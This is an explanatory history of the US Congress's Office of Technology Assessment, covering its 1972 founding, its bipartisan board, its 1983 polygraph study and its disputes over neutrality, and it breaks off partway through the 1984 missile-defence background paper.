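# The Office of Technology Assessment: publicly funded foresight and its abolition in 1995

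## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did Congress create it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that operated from 1974 to 1995 and studied the likely effects of new technologies. Congressional committees asked it about a technology's possible benefits and harms, and about the government's choices. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. The office issued about 750 publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history last updated in 2020. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, the year Congress stopped funding it. The law capped its staff at 143 employees, but the office reported about 200 people in the early 1990s, a figure that probably included contractors.

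Technology assessment is the study of a technology's probable good and bad effects to inform decisions about it. Hahn and Chalk (1972), in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, explained the term to members of Congress two months after the founding law passed. They emphasized indirect and delayed consequences, and they counted social inventions as technology alongside machines. They also denied that an assessment was a search for harms alone, a verdict on whether to use a technology, or a way to slow it down. Supporters of technology assessment had by then been making such denials for years.

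Foresight, a broader term than technology assessment, means organised work on what may happen and what could be done about it. It includes forecasts, scenarios and early warnings as well as assessments. It was never clear how much forecasting belonged in an assessment. Some academics treated technology assessment as futurism and others as analysis of what was already happening, according to *Science and Congress*, an essay in The New Atlantis on the office's legacy. One social scientist even published a "retrospective" assessment of the telephone in 1982.

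Congress already had support agencies, whose experts work for it and not for the president. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a part of the Library of Congress earlier called the Legislative Reference Service, answers legislators' questions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, audits government programs. Congress added the Congressional Budget Office in 1974.

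A US agency needs one law to create it and set its powers, and another, the yearly appropriation, to fund it. President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act on 13 October 1972, but the new agency had no funds until 1 November 1973, according to an annual report (Office of Technology Assessment, 1975). In 1995 Congress stopped funding the agency but did not repeal the founding law. PolicyRisk's *§472 Office of Technology Assessment*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code dated September 2026, still includes the section that creates the office.

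### The complaints of 1963

In the early 1960s, Congress was relying on other people's assessments to approve very large technical programs. NASA's budget had grown from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to CSRL's fact sheet *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics had to judge such budget requests, but most of the people best able to explain them worked for the president.

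Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces the office back to exchanges like one at a hearing on 22 January 1963. The committee's chairman, the California Democrat George Miller, said that members were not scientists and had "to take a great deal on faith", though they were no rubber stamp for the executive branch. A Republican colleague, James Fulton, added that the committee relied for information on the Bureau of the Budget, which belonged to the executive branch and offered no scientific judgement of the programs.

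Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska made a sharper criticism that August. He said committees were taking their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. He was objecting to a conflict of interest as much as to ignorance, and hiring a few more technical staff in the executive branch would not have addressed that conflict. Bartlett introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Science and Technology, which died in committee. He and Miller were both Democrats, as was President John F. Kennedy, so the dispute at this stage was between two branches of government and had little to do with party.

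Miller's committee set up a subcommittee on science, research and development under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, to work out what advice Congress needed. The subcommittee began hearings in October 1963. Even the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told it that the executive's activities had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with them. A 1964 staff study also found that Congress had a problem. It recommended making more use of the National Academy of Sciences, the private body that Congress had chartered to advise the government, and adding technically trained people to committee staffs and the Legislative Reference Service, but it did not propose a new agency.

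### Daddario's early warning

Daddario also wanted Congress to foresee the side effects of technology, and this interest gave the office its name. The environmental movement was growing after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book on the damage done by pesticides. Daddario was consulting privately with people from industry and universities who shared his concern.

In October 1966 his subcommittee published the report that first used the term "technology assessment". According to Hahn and Chalk's summary, the dangers it listed included unemployment caused by technology, toxic pesticides, pollution, radioactive waste, and the invasion of privacy by electronic snooping and computer data banks. The subcommittee concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system for both the good and bad results of technology. Daddario set a fairly modest standard for assessments, which would deal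 with consequences "that can be predicted with a useful degree of probability".

Daddario introduced a first bill in March 1967, mainly to start a discussion, and then commissioned studies. The Legislative Reference Service reviewed 14 past cases in which Congress had to gather technical information for itself. The National Academy of Engineering ran three trial assessments, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences studied how the government might organise technology assessment. Hearings followed in late 1969, and in April 1970 Daddario introduced a full bill for an Office of Technology Assessment.

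Kunkle describes Daddario as closer to a believer in the technical fix than to an enemy of technology. Daddario told the House that nearly every major problem had a technological cause, or a solution that depended at least partly on better use of technology.

### "Technology harassment"

Critics of the proposal expected regulation to follow if a government body decided which technologies had bad effects, and they began to talk of "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Kunkle found such fears at the aircraft maker Lockheed and at Bell Laboratories.

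In 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that he doubted any committee could work out the effects of technology, even past technology. The office faced this objection throughout its existence. Ruff argued that environmental damage came from a missing market, and he proposed that Congress charge polluters a fee, so that prices would curb the damage without experts having to trace every consequence. This is a serious argument about pollution, but it is less useful to a legislator who must vote next month on whether to fund a supersonic airliner.

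Daddario answered along roughly those lines, telling Ruff that his committee did not intend to "regulate every gadget that comes down" but wanted to understand the complicated programs that Congress itself was dealing with. In September 1970, the full committee's report on the bill described the office's functions as informational, with no power to control or recommend. *The Genie in the Bottle*, published in Resources, defended assessment from outside Congress. It argued that useful technologies can also fail to appear, because inventors cannot keep the benefits for long, so assessment could speed up technological development as well as slow it down.

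Daddario had begun with the effects of technology on society at large, but these replies narrowed his idea to a source of information about federal programs. The change also brought him back to the complaint of 1963, which had more support. Congress was then fighting the Nixon administration over an anti-ballistic missile system and the supersonic transport, and in both disputes members suspected that the expert advice was tainted. By 1970 Daddario was telling the subcommittee that Congress could be an equal branch of government only if it had technical information of its own.

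### The House debate

The bill's backers tried to bring it to the House floor in September 1970 but lost on a point of order, and it did not reach a vote that year. By the time the House took it up on 8 February 1972, Daddario had left to run for governor of Connecticut, and John Davis of Georgia was managing the bill.

Charles Mosher of Ohio, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, gave the best-known speech. He said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Most proposals for new technologies came from those agencies, and their own people then gave the expert testimony. Members needed their own source of advice so they could ask sharper questions.

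The opponents who spoke that day worried more about power and money than about regulation. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that the committee's report had called the office's board a "policymaking body", and Davis immediately dropped the phrase. H.R. Gross of Iowa objected to "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the GAO could not hire the few people needed. Mosher had already answered that idea earlier in the debate, arguing that the GAO examined programs after the fact, when the water was "over the dam", while the new office would look ahead.

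Lester Jayson, the director of the Legislative Reference Service, had given a more careful answer to the same question in 1970. He said that housing the work in an existing agency would save on overheads, but that any important assessment was bound to be controversial, and his staff had no experience of publicly defending their work against interests that wanted to change or suppress it. He said a body doing this work would need respect, lasting public support and protection from powerful factions, and he did not think any government agency had all three.

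### The Brooks amendment

The last business before the vote was an amendment from Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, about who would sit on the board. The bill before the House provided for eleven members:

- two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber;
- four members of the public, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent;
- the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, and the director of the CRS;
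- the director of the new office, whom the rest of the board would choose.

Brooks counted six of the ten members who would owe their seats directly or indirectly to the president: the four public members, the Comptroller General, and the head of the CRS, who is selected by the Librarian of Congress, another presidential appointee. Those six could choose the office's director, who would give them a seventh vote against the four legislators. With a margin of 7 to 4, Brooks said, "you do not have to be very good to run an agency".

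The count is a little unfair because it assumes that everyone who had ever held a presidential appointment would vote as the president wished, including the heads of two agencies that worked for Congress. But Brooks had found a weakness in the committee's proposal, which called for an office independent of the executive while letting the president name the largest bloc on its board.

His amendment replaced the whole board with ten legislators, three from the majority party and two from the minority in each chamber. It also took away the director's power to start assessments. The House adopted it by 29 votes to 19.

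The bill texts in *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the office's legislative history, show that early drafts filled the entire board with members of the public and that later versions reduced their number to none.

| Version of the bill | Legislators | Public members | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1967 | 0 | 5 | none |
| April 1970 | 4 | 7 | heads of GAO and the Legislative Reference Service |
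| July 1970 | 4 | 6 | the same two, and the office's director |
| August 1971 | 4 | 4 | heads of GAO and CRS, and the office's director |
| House, February 1972 | 10 (3 to 2 for the majority party in each chamber) | 0 | none |
| Senate, September 1972, and final law | 12 (3 to 3 in each chamber) | 0 | the office's director, without a vote |

The House then passed the amended bill by 256 to 118. Democrats supported it by 180 to 39, while Republicans narrowly opposed it, 79 to 76. The Democratic votes in favour outnumbered all the votes against.

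Equal party numbers came later, and Brooks opposed them. At a Senate hearing in March 1972, he argued that the board should reflect the majority and minority in Congress, because those with the responsibility needed the authority to act. Davis asked for equal numbers from both parties if the board was to consist only of legislators. Mosher also wanted parity, so that the board would not work like an ordinary joint committee. The Senate agreed with them, and its version, which passed without debate on 14 September, had three members from each party in each chamber. Kunkle credits the equal split to the conference that settled the differences between the House and Senate bills, but the conference kept what the Senate had already written. The final law also created an advisory council with ten public members, who could advise the board but not vote on it.

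### Which aim carried the bill

The office thus had two founding aims, to give early warning of what technology might do and to provide advice that did not come from the president's side. Kunkle argues that the bill would have failed without the second aim. The House voted on passage only after Brooks had won, so no vote tests this claim directly, but the circumstances support it. Five years of bills and studies on early warning had produced no law. On the floor, supporters from both parties appealed to the balance between the branches, and Brooks, who cared most about control, was satisfied with the result. Aviation Week (1972), a magazine for an industry with good reason to fear "harassment", described the bill as giving Congress an independent way to check technological claims. M. Anthony Mills, writing in *National Review*, adds that early advocates wanted not only technical information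 but also to restore Congress as a place where the country could deliberate about technology.

Early warning survived in the text of the Act, which made it the office's basic function to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. But the right to request an assessment went first to committee chairmen, and then to the board. Brooks had wanted to abolish the director's power to start studies, but the Senate restored it on condition that the director consult the board.

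## How did the bipartisan board and the assessments work?

Under the Act, which Hahn and Chalk reprinted in their guide, the board set the office's policies and a director carried them out. Twelve legislators sat on the board. The president pro tempore of the Senate appointed the six senators and the Speaker of the House appointed the six representatives, three from each party in each chamber.

The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each two-year Congress. The board's House members chose the chairman from among themselves in even-numbered Congresses, and its senators did the same in odd-numbered ones. The vice chairman came from the other chamber. The Act did not require the two to belong to different parties, but they often did. Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired the first board with the Republican Charles Mosher as vice chairman, according to the Office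 of Technology Assessment's first annual report. Ten years later the Democrat Morris Udall was chairman and the Republican Ted Stevens was vice chairman, and they were due to swap places in the next Congress, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Each party had six votes, so neither could form a majority alone. The board needed a majority of its members to issue a subpoena or report any recommendation. Hahn and Chalk pointed out that the board had all the powers of a congressional committee, but according to The New Atlantis, the office apparently never used its subpoena power. It may not have needed to, because the Act required executive departments to supply information on request, and many outside experts were glad to help.

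The board chose Emilio Daddario as the first director. It appointed directors for six years but could remove them sooner, and the Act set no grounds for removal, so the fixed term gave them little protection from the board. The board also had to approve the director's choice of deputy, and it could withhold a report from the public for reasons the freedom-of-information law allowed.

### Who could ask for a study

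Only the board, the director, and the chairmen of congressional committees could ask for a study. A chairman could act for himself, for the committee's senior minority member, or for a majority of the committee.

Mosher had explained the restriction to the House in 1972, in a passage Kunkle quotes. He said any member could send a question to the Library of Congress, but the new office would do much larger studies, on major decisions already before a committee. The limit was also practical, since an office with 42 staff in its first year could not have handled requests from 535 legislators.

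An ordinary member who wanted a study therefore had to persuade a chairman to ask for it. For a minority member, that chairman belonged to the other party. Some members wrote to the Office of Technology Assessment anyway. Its report on 1975 lists several such letters, including one from Representatives Conte and McFall, who wanted an independent contractor to audit the safety of Washington's transit system. The list puts even subcommittee chairmen under "Other Members of the Congress".

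Board members could request a study themselves, without needing a committee chairman to ask for them. In August 1975 Stevens asked how Congress could speed up new methods of recovering oil, and the office began a study before the end of the year. Three committees had also sent requests on related matters.

Only thirty-one legislators served on the board in the office's lifetime, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a New York Republican who was one of them. Houghton also reports that the office served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. Most other legislators received summaries of studies that someone else had ordered. Demand for the office's work was thus strongest among senior legislators, who could do a lot for the office but were few.

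### From request to publication

Work on a study usually began before the formal request. Staff talked with committee members and their aides about what they needed, and The New Atlantis reports that staff sometimes planted the idea for a study. The committee's chairman then sent a letter requesting the study. According to The New Atlantis, the office also required the consent of the committee's senior minority member, though the Act did not. But *The Assessment Process*, the office's own account from around the time it closed, describes joint requests only as the usual practice.

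The staff then checked whether they had the resources for the study and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. They usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject, so that the study would not surprise a powerful chairman. The director submitted a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

The board had to be selective from the start. By the end of 1975 the office had received 73 requests in two years. During 1975 it had the resources to work on 29 and plan for 12 more. With advice from the advisory council, the board adopted eleven questions for choosing among proposals. Some suited an early-warning body, such as whether a technology's effects would be irreversible and whether the subject was likely to become a major national issue. Others favoured subjects already on Congress's agenda, such as how soon the effects would come and how likely Congress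 was to act on the report.

After the board approved a study, a small staff team took it on and assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The office sought members who disagreed with each other and did not try to bring them to a consensus. It also kept responsibility for the conclusions, so panel members did not have to endorse findings they disagreed with. Contractors supplied data analysis, case studies and other specialised work.

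Some studies involved the public as well as experts. For an early assessment of offshore energy development near New Jersey and Delaware, the office held workshops for residents and sent out a brochure with a questionnaire. According to Houghton, nearly 15,000 people were involved.

Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft report. After the director approved it, the board reviewed it and authorised its release. The requesting committee received the report first, every member of Congress got a summary, and then the office published it. A flow chart in *The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's closing record, shows press conferences, staff briefings and congressional hearings after publication. According to Houghton, its staff testified to committees more than once a week at the busiest times. A full assessment normally took one to two years.

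### The polygraph study

In 1983 the office studied lie detectors, following most of these stages on a smaller scale. It published the results as a technical memorandum, which was narrower than a full assessment.

A polygraph records a person's physical responses to a series of questions. An examiner then compares the responses to different questions and infers whether the person is being truthful. In 1965 and again in 1976, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that there was not enough evidence that this method worked.

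On 3 February 1983 the same committee asked the office to review the evidence. The committee's chairman, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, made the request. Brooks's amendment eleven years earlier had put legislators in sole charge of the board.

The question became more urgent while the office was working on it. In March 1983 the Defense Department drafted rules that would let it screen people with access to highly classified information. On 11 March President Reagan authorised agencies to require tests in leak investigations and to penalise employees who refused. In October the administration announced a policy allowing screening across the government.

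The committee had asked only about scientific validity, meaning how accurately the test distinguishes truth from deception, so the office set aside privacy, ethics, constitutional rights and even the test's usefulness to investigators. The question was much narrower than technology assessment as Hahn and Chalk had defined it, but it was probably the one that science could help with most.

Fred Wood of the office's communications program directed the project, and the principal author was Leonard Saxe, an outside psychologist from Boston University. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) lists a twelve-member panel that included the president of a polygraph firm and a lobbyist for public employees' unions. David Lykken, a psychologist well known for his criticism of lie detection, sat on it with David Raskin, who defended the test's use in criminal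 cases. Both had run experiments that the study was reviewing. Because the panel did not have to reach a verdict, including both men gave each side's evidence a critic without creating a conflict of interest.

More than 40 other people gave information or advice or reviewed drafts. They included officials from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), members of the polygraph trade, academic psychologists and a civil liberties advocate.

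The Act barred the office from running laboratories, and the team did no experiments of its own. It surveyed how federal agencies used the test and analysed two kinds of published research. Field studies compared the results of examinations in real investigations with confessions, court outcomes or the judgement of a panel. "Analog" studies simulated an investigation, so the researchers knew who was lying. But the real cases might not be typical, and a simulation might not resemble an investigation with someone's job or liberty at stake.

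The survey found that federal agencies gave about 23,000 polygraph tests in 1982, up from about 7,000 in 1973. The NSA gave almost half of the 1982 tests. Apart from the NSA and the CIA, agencies used the polygraph overwhelmingly for criminal investigations, and they gave only 261 tests over three years to investigate leaks.

The team concluded that no single figure could express the polygraph's accuracy, because examiners, questions and purposes varied too much between uses. For investigations of specific crimes, it found meaningful evidence that the test did better than chance, but with error rates that could be significant. The evidence for screening employees was far weaker. The team found only four directly relevant studies, all with serious design flaws, and none had tested the uses the administration was proposing. The office acknowledged that the NSA and the CIA considered screening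 useful, but replied that usefulness was different from validity. It also warned that people with training might beat the test and innocent people might fail it.

The office published the memorandum in November 1983, nine months after the request. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the test. The New Atlantis attributes the law "in no small part" to the office's findings.

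The connection is plausible but looser than that phrase suggests. The office had examined the testing of federal employees, while the 1988 Act restricted private employers and exempted the government. But the study's finding that screening lacked good evidence was as relevant to shop job applicants as to intelligence officers. The study may well have helped to change the law for private employers, though not the federal policies it examined.

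### Money and staff

A typical project cost about half a million dollars, according to The New Atlantis, and the mature office had 20 to 30 under way at a time. Houghton gives a higher range of 30 to 60 projects in progress, with about 20 new ones a year.

Estimates of how many outsiders took part each year vary even more. The New Atlantis puts the number at about 2,000, Houghton at up to 1,500 in some years, and the Office of Technology Assessment at nearly 5,000. The last figure looks high because it would mean well over a hundred people per project, but even the lowest is several times the size of the staff.

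The Congressional Research Service traces the office's appropriation from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to its nominal peak in 1995. The increase was fairly steady, and the Heritage Foundation gives intermediate figures of $12.1 million for 1982 and $15.6 million for 1985. Adjusted for inflation, the budget roughly quadrupled between 1974 and its peak in 1992, then fell about 5 percent by 1995.

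The office's staff grew from 42 in 1974 to 151 in 1977, and Congress capped it at 130 in the office's appropriation for 1978. Congress raised the cap to 139 for 1984 and to 143 for 1985, where it stayed until the office closed. The cap did not cover contractors, so the office could still hire them for particular studies. By the end, about 40 percent of the researchers held temporary appointments, and 58 percent had doctorates.

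In 1972 Hahn and Chalk expected a contractor to carry out each assessment while the office's staff supervised. Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat who chaired the board in 1975 and 1976, wrote that the office had been "sold to the Congress from start to finish" on this basis. He believed it would have had no money without the promise of a small staff. Over time, however, the office's own staff came to do most of the research and writing. This made the office more expert, but it also moved it further from the small contracting body that Congress had agreed to fund.

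### The advisory council and the early-warning aim

The advisory council included ten public members and the heads of the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Early supporters of technology assessment had hoped that outsiders like the public members would watch technology for Congress and decide what needed study. But the Act gave them little power to do so. The board appointed them, and they could review the office's work or propose studies only "upon request by the Board".

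According to Kunkle, when council members began to discuss ideas such as better environmental policy at their first joint meeting with the board, board member Mosher interrupted to remind them that neither body made policy and that Congress would rebel if the office seemed to be making it. To find subjects, the office first surveyed congressional staff about their legislative priorities.

The first study went ahead without the council's advice. Kennedy wanted help for the Senate health subcommittee he also chaired, where drug manufacturers and government experts had given conflicting testimony about generic drugs. The council was supposed to comment on proposals before the board approved them, but it was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", and Daddario agreed to go ahead.

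Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology and the council's first chairman, announced in 1975 that he was stepping down as chairman. Kunkle attributes this to the council's loss of influence, but Brown's letter to Teague of 10 December that year only partly supports this. He wrote that members often had very little time to comment before the board approved a study, and that they had come to question the council's value. But he also blamed the members, himself above all, for putting in too little time, and thought their varied backgrounds made it hard for them to agree. He did not describe stepping down as a protest. After two years as chairman, he stayed on the council and took charge of its work on a new program about research policy.

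Brown praised the generic drugs study as good and useful, but he worried that many committees were asking for literature searches, economic studies or reviews of existing programs, which he thought the other support agencies could do. He urged the board to refuse more of these requests and to set a balance between short-term and long-term work, because the council had always seen early warning as part of the office's job.

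Teague replied two months later that he agreed with most of the letter. He invited the council to identify long-range subjects whose importance Congress might not yet see, which was close to Daddario's original idea, but he offered it no new power. He also reminded Brown that, under the Act, the office consisted only of the board and the director, and the council was there to assist. Frequent joint meetings, he said, were very difficult because of legislators' schedules.

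In these years, one of the council's subcommittees spent 15 months collecting views on what the office should study, including at regional meetings with citizens. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted a check on the Pentagon's estimates of civilian damage from a limited nuclear attack, council member Jerome Wiesner led a panel that found the estimates had left out some likely effects. So the board valued the council's expertise, but mostly on questions that someone in Congress had already asked.

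In the annual report on 1975, Daddario described the office more modestly than he had before, writing that technology assessment was "not primarily an exercise in forecasting or prophecy". He had never promised prophecy, but he had asked for an early-warning system, and the office he now ran mostly answered requests from congressional committees.

His successor, Russell Peterson, tried to revive the older aim. Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took advice from more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of priorities that covered large subjects such as water and food supply. The New Atlantis reports that the council was delighted but Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on the board, objected strongly to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half, to lead the National Audubon Society,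 a conservation group. He had long wanted that job, but he also said he left partly to remove a source of antagonism.

The next director, the physicist John Gibbons, served until 1993. He introduced an annual survey of what committees needed, which let the office prepare for requests before they arrived. The survey and the ideas that staff suggested in conversation allowed the office to provide some early warning, as long as a chairman could be persuaded to ask for it.

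## How did the office guard its reputation for neutrality, and was the reputation deserved?

In its first years, the office did little to keep its staff separate from the legislators who governed it. Several board members placed their own aides there. According to a 1984 New York Times article, which the office reprinted in its closing record, many early employees worked almost directly for board members. The board's even split between the parties kept either one from taking over the office, but nothing stopped individual members from controlling parts of it.

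Edward Kennedy attracted most of the suspicion. According to The New Atlantis, the magazine National Review worried in 1973, before the office opened, that he would turn it into a "political weapon". He became chairman of the office's board for the second time in early 1977.

### The crisis of 1977

In May 1977 Daddario announced his resignation. A few days later William Safire, a conservative New York Times columnist who had written speeches for Nixon, claimed that Kennedy had forced Daddario out and meant to install his own aide, Ellis Mottur, as director. That autumn Colin Norman traced the story in Technology Review to the board's vice chairman, Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican. Holt had resigned within a week of Daddario, complaining of a "one-man operation". Senator Richard Schweiker, also a Republican, left a week after her, saying only that he no longer had time. In July a conference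 committee cut about $1.6 million from the office's budget request and ordered it to reduce its staff.

Holt had lost three arguments with Kennedy before she quit. Kennedy opposed reappointing J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, to the advisory council, citing his poor attendance, but Holt thought the real reason was Bucy's views. Kennedy wanted the council to review the office's work, and she thought it was too close to him to do so fairly. He also proposed a quick study of the data behind a planned ban on the artificial sweetener saccharin. Holt said he only wanted support for a position he already held.

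According to Norman, the board seldom voted on major questions, but when it did, the dissenters were Holt, the two other House Republicans and Olin Teague, a House Democrat. The Senate Republicans did not dissent, so the board was dividing by chamber at least as much as by party. Giving the parties equal numbers of seats could not stop one energetic senator from getting his way if colleagues from both parties were content to follow him. Norman thought Kennedy prevailed partly because he took more interest in the office than anyone else on the board.

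The claim that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out looks weak. Daddario wrote in his resignation letter that he had always planned to leave once the office was past its first phase, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*. A departing official might write that anyway, but Norman also reported that Daddario had long been saying he planned to leave at that point. Decades later, Daddario told The New Atlantis that he did not recall Kennedy interfering.

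The complaint about Mottur had more substance. In *Interview 1 with Ellis Mottur* (2009), an oral history recorded in 2006, Mottur said he was "technically the assistant director of OTA" but was "always dealing directly with and for Ted". He was speaking fondly of Kennedy and had no reason to invent a detail that embarrassed them both. But Norman found that most of the senators on the board had aides working in the office, so Kennedy was doing what his colleagues did, only more conspicuously. Kunkle notes that Mottur withdrew his candidacy for director and later left the office.

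Holt complained about appointments and about studies nobody had yet done, and Norman judged that the dispute had more to do with how the office operated than with the quality of its work. That did little to help the office, because once a senator's aide was helping to run it, outsiders could not easily tell whether a report was honest or just politically convenient.

### What Peterson and Gibbons changed

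Before Russell Peterson accepted the directorship, the heads of the National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Engineering and the Institute of Medicine warned him not to take it unless he could hire and fire. He took the job and ended the placement of aides. Two senators on the board, one from each party, objected, and one privately threatened to cut the budget in half. Peterson told The New Atlantis that he replied he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation.

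This account is Peterson's own, given a quarter of a century later, and it is very favorable to him. But the New York Times had already reported in 1984 that he won complete control of staff appointments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act let the director appoint staff under policies set by the board, so Peterson needed only the board to stop interfering, not a new law. A later board could therefore have taken the power back.

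Historians differ about Peterson. Adam Keiper, in The New Atlantis, gives him most of the credit for the office's survival after 1977, while Kunkle writes that under him the office tried to take a more assertive role "and was nearly eliminated". They are mostly describing different kinds of independence. Peterson wanted to choose his own staff, which Congress tolerated. He also wanted to choose the subjects the office studied, and Congress resisted that. His list of priorities pleased the advisory council but angered Orrin Hatch. The 1984 article supports this reading. It reports that Peterson was criticized for neglecting committees' immediate requests, and that his successor, John Gibbons, kept the power to hire and became more responsive to the committees.

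Peterson was independent of the board, but he was not neutral. His deputy director later described him as an "avowed environmentalist" who would not tolerate opposition, and said it was very hard to run the office if advocacy overwhelmed analysis.

According to Kunkle, many insiders saw Gibbons's appointment in 1979 as the office's last chance. Gibbons ended the cost overruns and concentrated on giving committees reliable information. Reppert reported in an Associated Press story, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (1988), that the office had largely overcome the suspicion that it served Kennedy's ambitions. Gibbons told him that a ten-minute walk from the Capitol was about the right distance, because it kept the staff out of the daily fights but close enough to take part.

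The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an essay in favour of rebuilding the office, describes the repair as distancing the board from the office's work. It says the board stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels. The board still had to approve each full assessment, so legislators kept control over what the office studied while giving up most of their control over who did the work.

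### The everyday protections

The office did not ask applicants about their politics. This broke the link between staff and particular legislators, but it could not balance the staff's opinions. Former employees told The New Atlantis that their colleagues were "80 to 90 percent Democratic". Because the office recruited researchers with doctorates, its staff might have been lopsided whatever it did, and asking applicants how they voted would have brought back the problem Peterson had just removed.

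The advisory panels were partly a remedy for this. Putting opponents on the same panel gave each interest a chance to catch mistakes before publication, and made it harder for anyone to complain later that they hadn't been consulted. According to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, the director also received a memo with each finished draft that listed the reviewers' main criticisms and the staff's replies. The board got the same memo with the final report, so its members could see criticisms the staff had rejected. The project team still decided which criticisms to accept, so the system depended on choosing a good panel and on the staff taking it seriously.

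A 1993 study of the drug industry shows how the office handled a subject where people were already angry. Critics accused drug companies of profiteering from government research, and the companies pointed to the cost and risk of bringing a drug to market. The panel included economists, activists and company officials, both liberal and conservative. The staff took neither side in the main dispute, but they did make the pointed finding that the government's own health laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in drug development.

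The office's best-known protection was offering policy options instead of recommendations. After setting out the facts, the staff described several things Congress might do, with the case for and against each. The idea was that people with different aims can still share the same facts, and that elected politicians should choose between those aims. M. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1995 that legislators on opposite sides of an issue often cited the same report.

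George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, disliked this approach. He told the New York Times in 1984 that Congress might need "clear strategic advice" more than a list of options. Four years later he told Reppert that the office should at least have the opportunity to say which option was best.

Brown had a point, but making recommendations would also have affected who sat on the panels. The National Academies usually require a study committee to agree on a position and make recommendations. Roger Herdman, the office's last director, later worked there and told The New Atlantis that the academies sometimes designed panels so that no members had conflicting views. The office could include people with opposing views on the same panel because it never asked them to agree on a position.

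Gibbons also tried to keep out of partisan fights. His staff settled most disagreements with board members' aides before the board met. Warner found that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that members usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation. Kunkle thinks this caution had a drawback, because an office that stays out of controversy to look unbiased "risks becoming invisible", a phrase he takes from Lewis Branscomb, a physicist who served on the advisory council.

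The office could not avoid every dispute. Republicans complained about its reports on industrial policy, and Democrats disliked some of its work on deregulation. When it studied unorthodox cancer treatments, advocates of the treatments said the official in charge was likely to be biased because he had worked at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading conventional cancer hospital. Gibbons rejected the charge, and protesters came to the building in 1990.

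### Bimber's explanation

To explain this neutrality, the political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), focuses on the incentives that an institution's structure creates rather than on Gibbons's good judgement. An expert with one master has good reason to supply arguments for what the master already wants, but an expert who works for Congress has many masters, in two parties and two chambers, and any of them may have a say over next year's budget. Taking sides pleases some of them and makes enemies of the rest, so on this view experts stay neutral to survive, by being useful to all of them without committing to any.

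The office's history fits quite well with the idea that staff are more neutral when they answer to many people instead of one. When board members' aides filled some of its posts, each of them answered to one member and behaved accordingly. After Peterson ended that arrangement, the staff answered to the board and the committees as a group, and the office gained its reputation for neutrality within a decade. But Gibbons arrived at almost the same time, so we can't tell how much of the reputation came from the new structure and how much from his habits.

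No single legislator could have abolished the office, whereas the president's science advisers answered to one person. Some of them opposed Nixon's anti-ballistic missile and supersonic transport programs before Congress, and in January 1973 he abolished their committee.

The theory looks incomplete when applied to the other support agencies. The Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office avoid recommending policies, as the theory would predict. But the General Accounting Office also worked for all of Congress, and it regularly criticised federal programs and recommended changes, so having many masters evidently does not limit an agency to offering options. The difference may be that an auditor can judge a program against a law Congress has already passed, while the office usually wrote about choices Congress had yet to make.

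Bimber's incentive depends on both parties having real power over the experts, and the office's arrangements gave House Republicans only part of that power. Democrats controlled the House and chaired all its committees from the time the office began work until January 1995. In that period, Republicans controlled the Senate only from 1981 to 1987. The Congressional Research Service quotes one scholar who thought it unsurprising, given Democratic dominance, that the minority party would raise concerns about bias.

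### The missile-defence paper

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defences against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". Interest in Congress grew quickly, and the office expected a formal request for a study. It commissioned Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former member of its staff, to do preliminary work on whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down missiles heading for the United States.

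In November 1983, when the work was about half done, two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Democrat Paul Tsongas and Republican Larry Pressler, asked the office to publish it before hearings planned for April. The office issued it as a background paper, a category with looser rules than a full assessment. The paper had no advisory panel, and Carter did all of the analysis.

The board did not have to approve background papers, because the director and the board had long interpreted the Act's rules on "assessment activities" as covering only full-scale reports. The director could also spend up to $30,000 on a preliminary study without asking the board, and Warner found that Carter's paper had cost $29,700. The office sent it to board members on Monday 23 April 1984, and Pressler released it the next day, although members normally had at least three days' notice.

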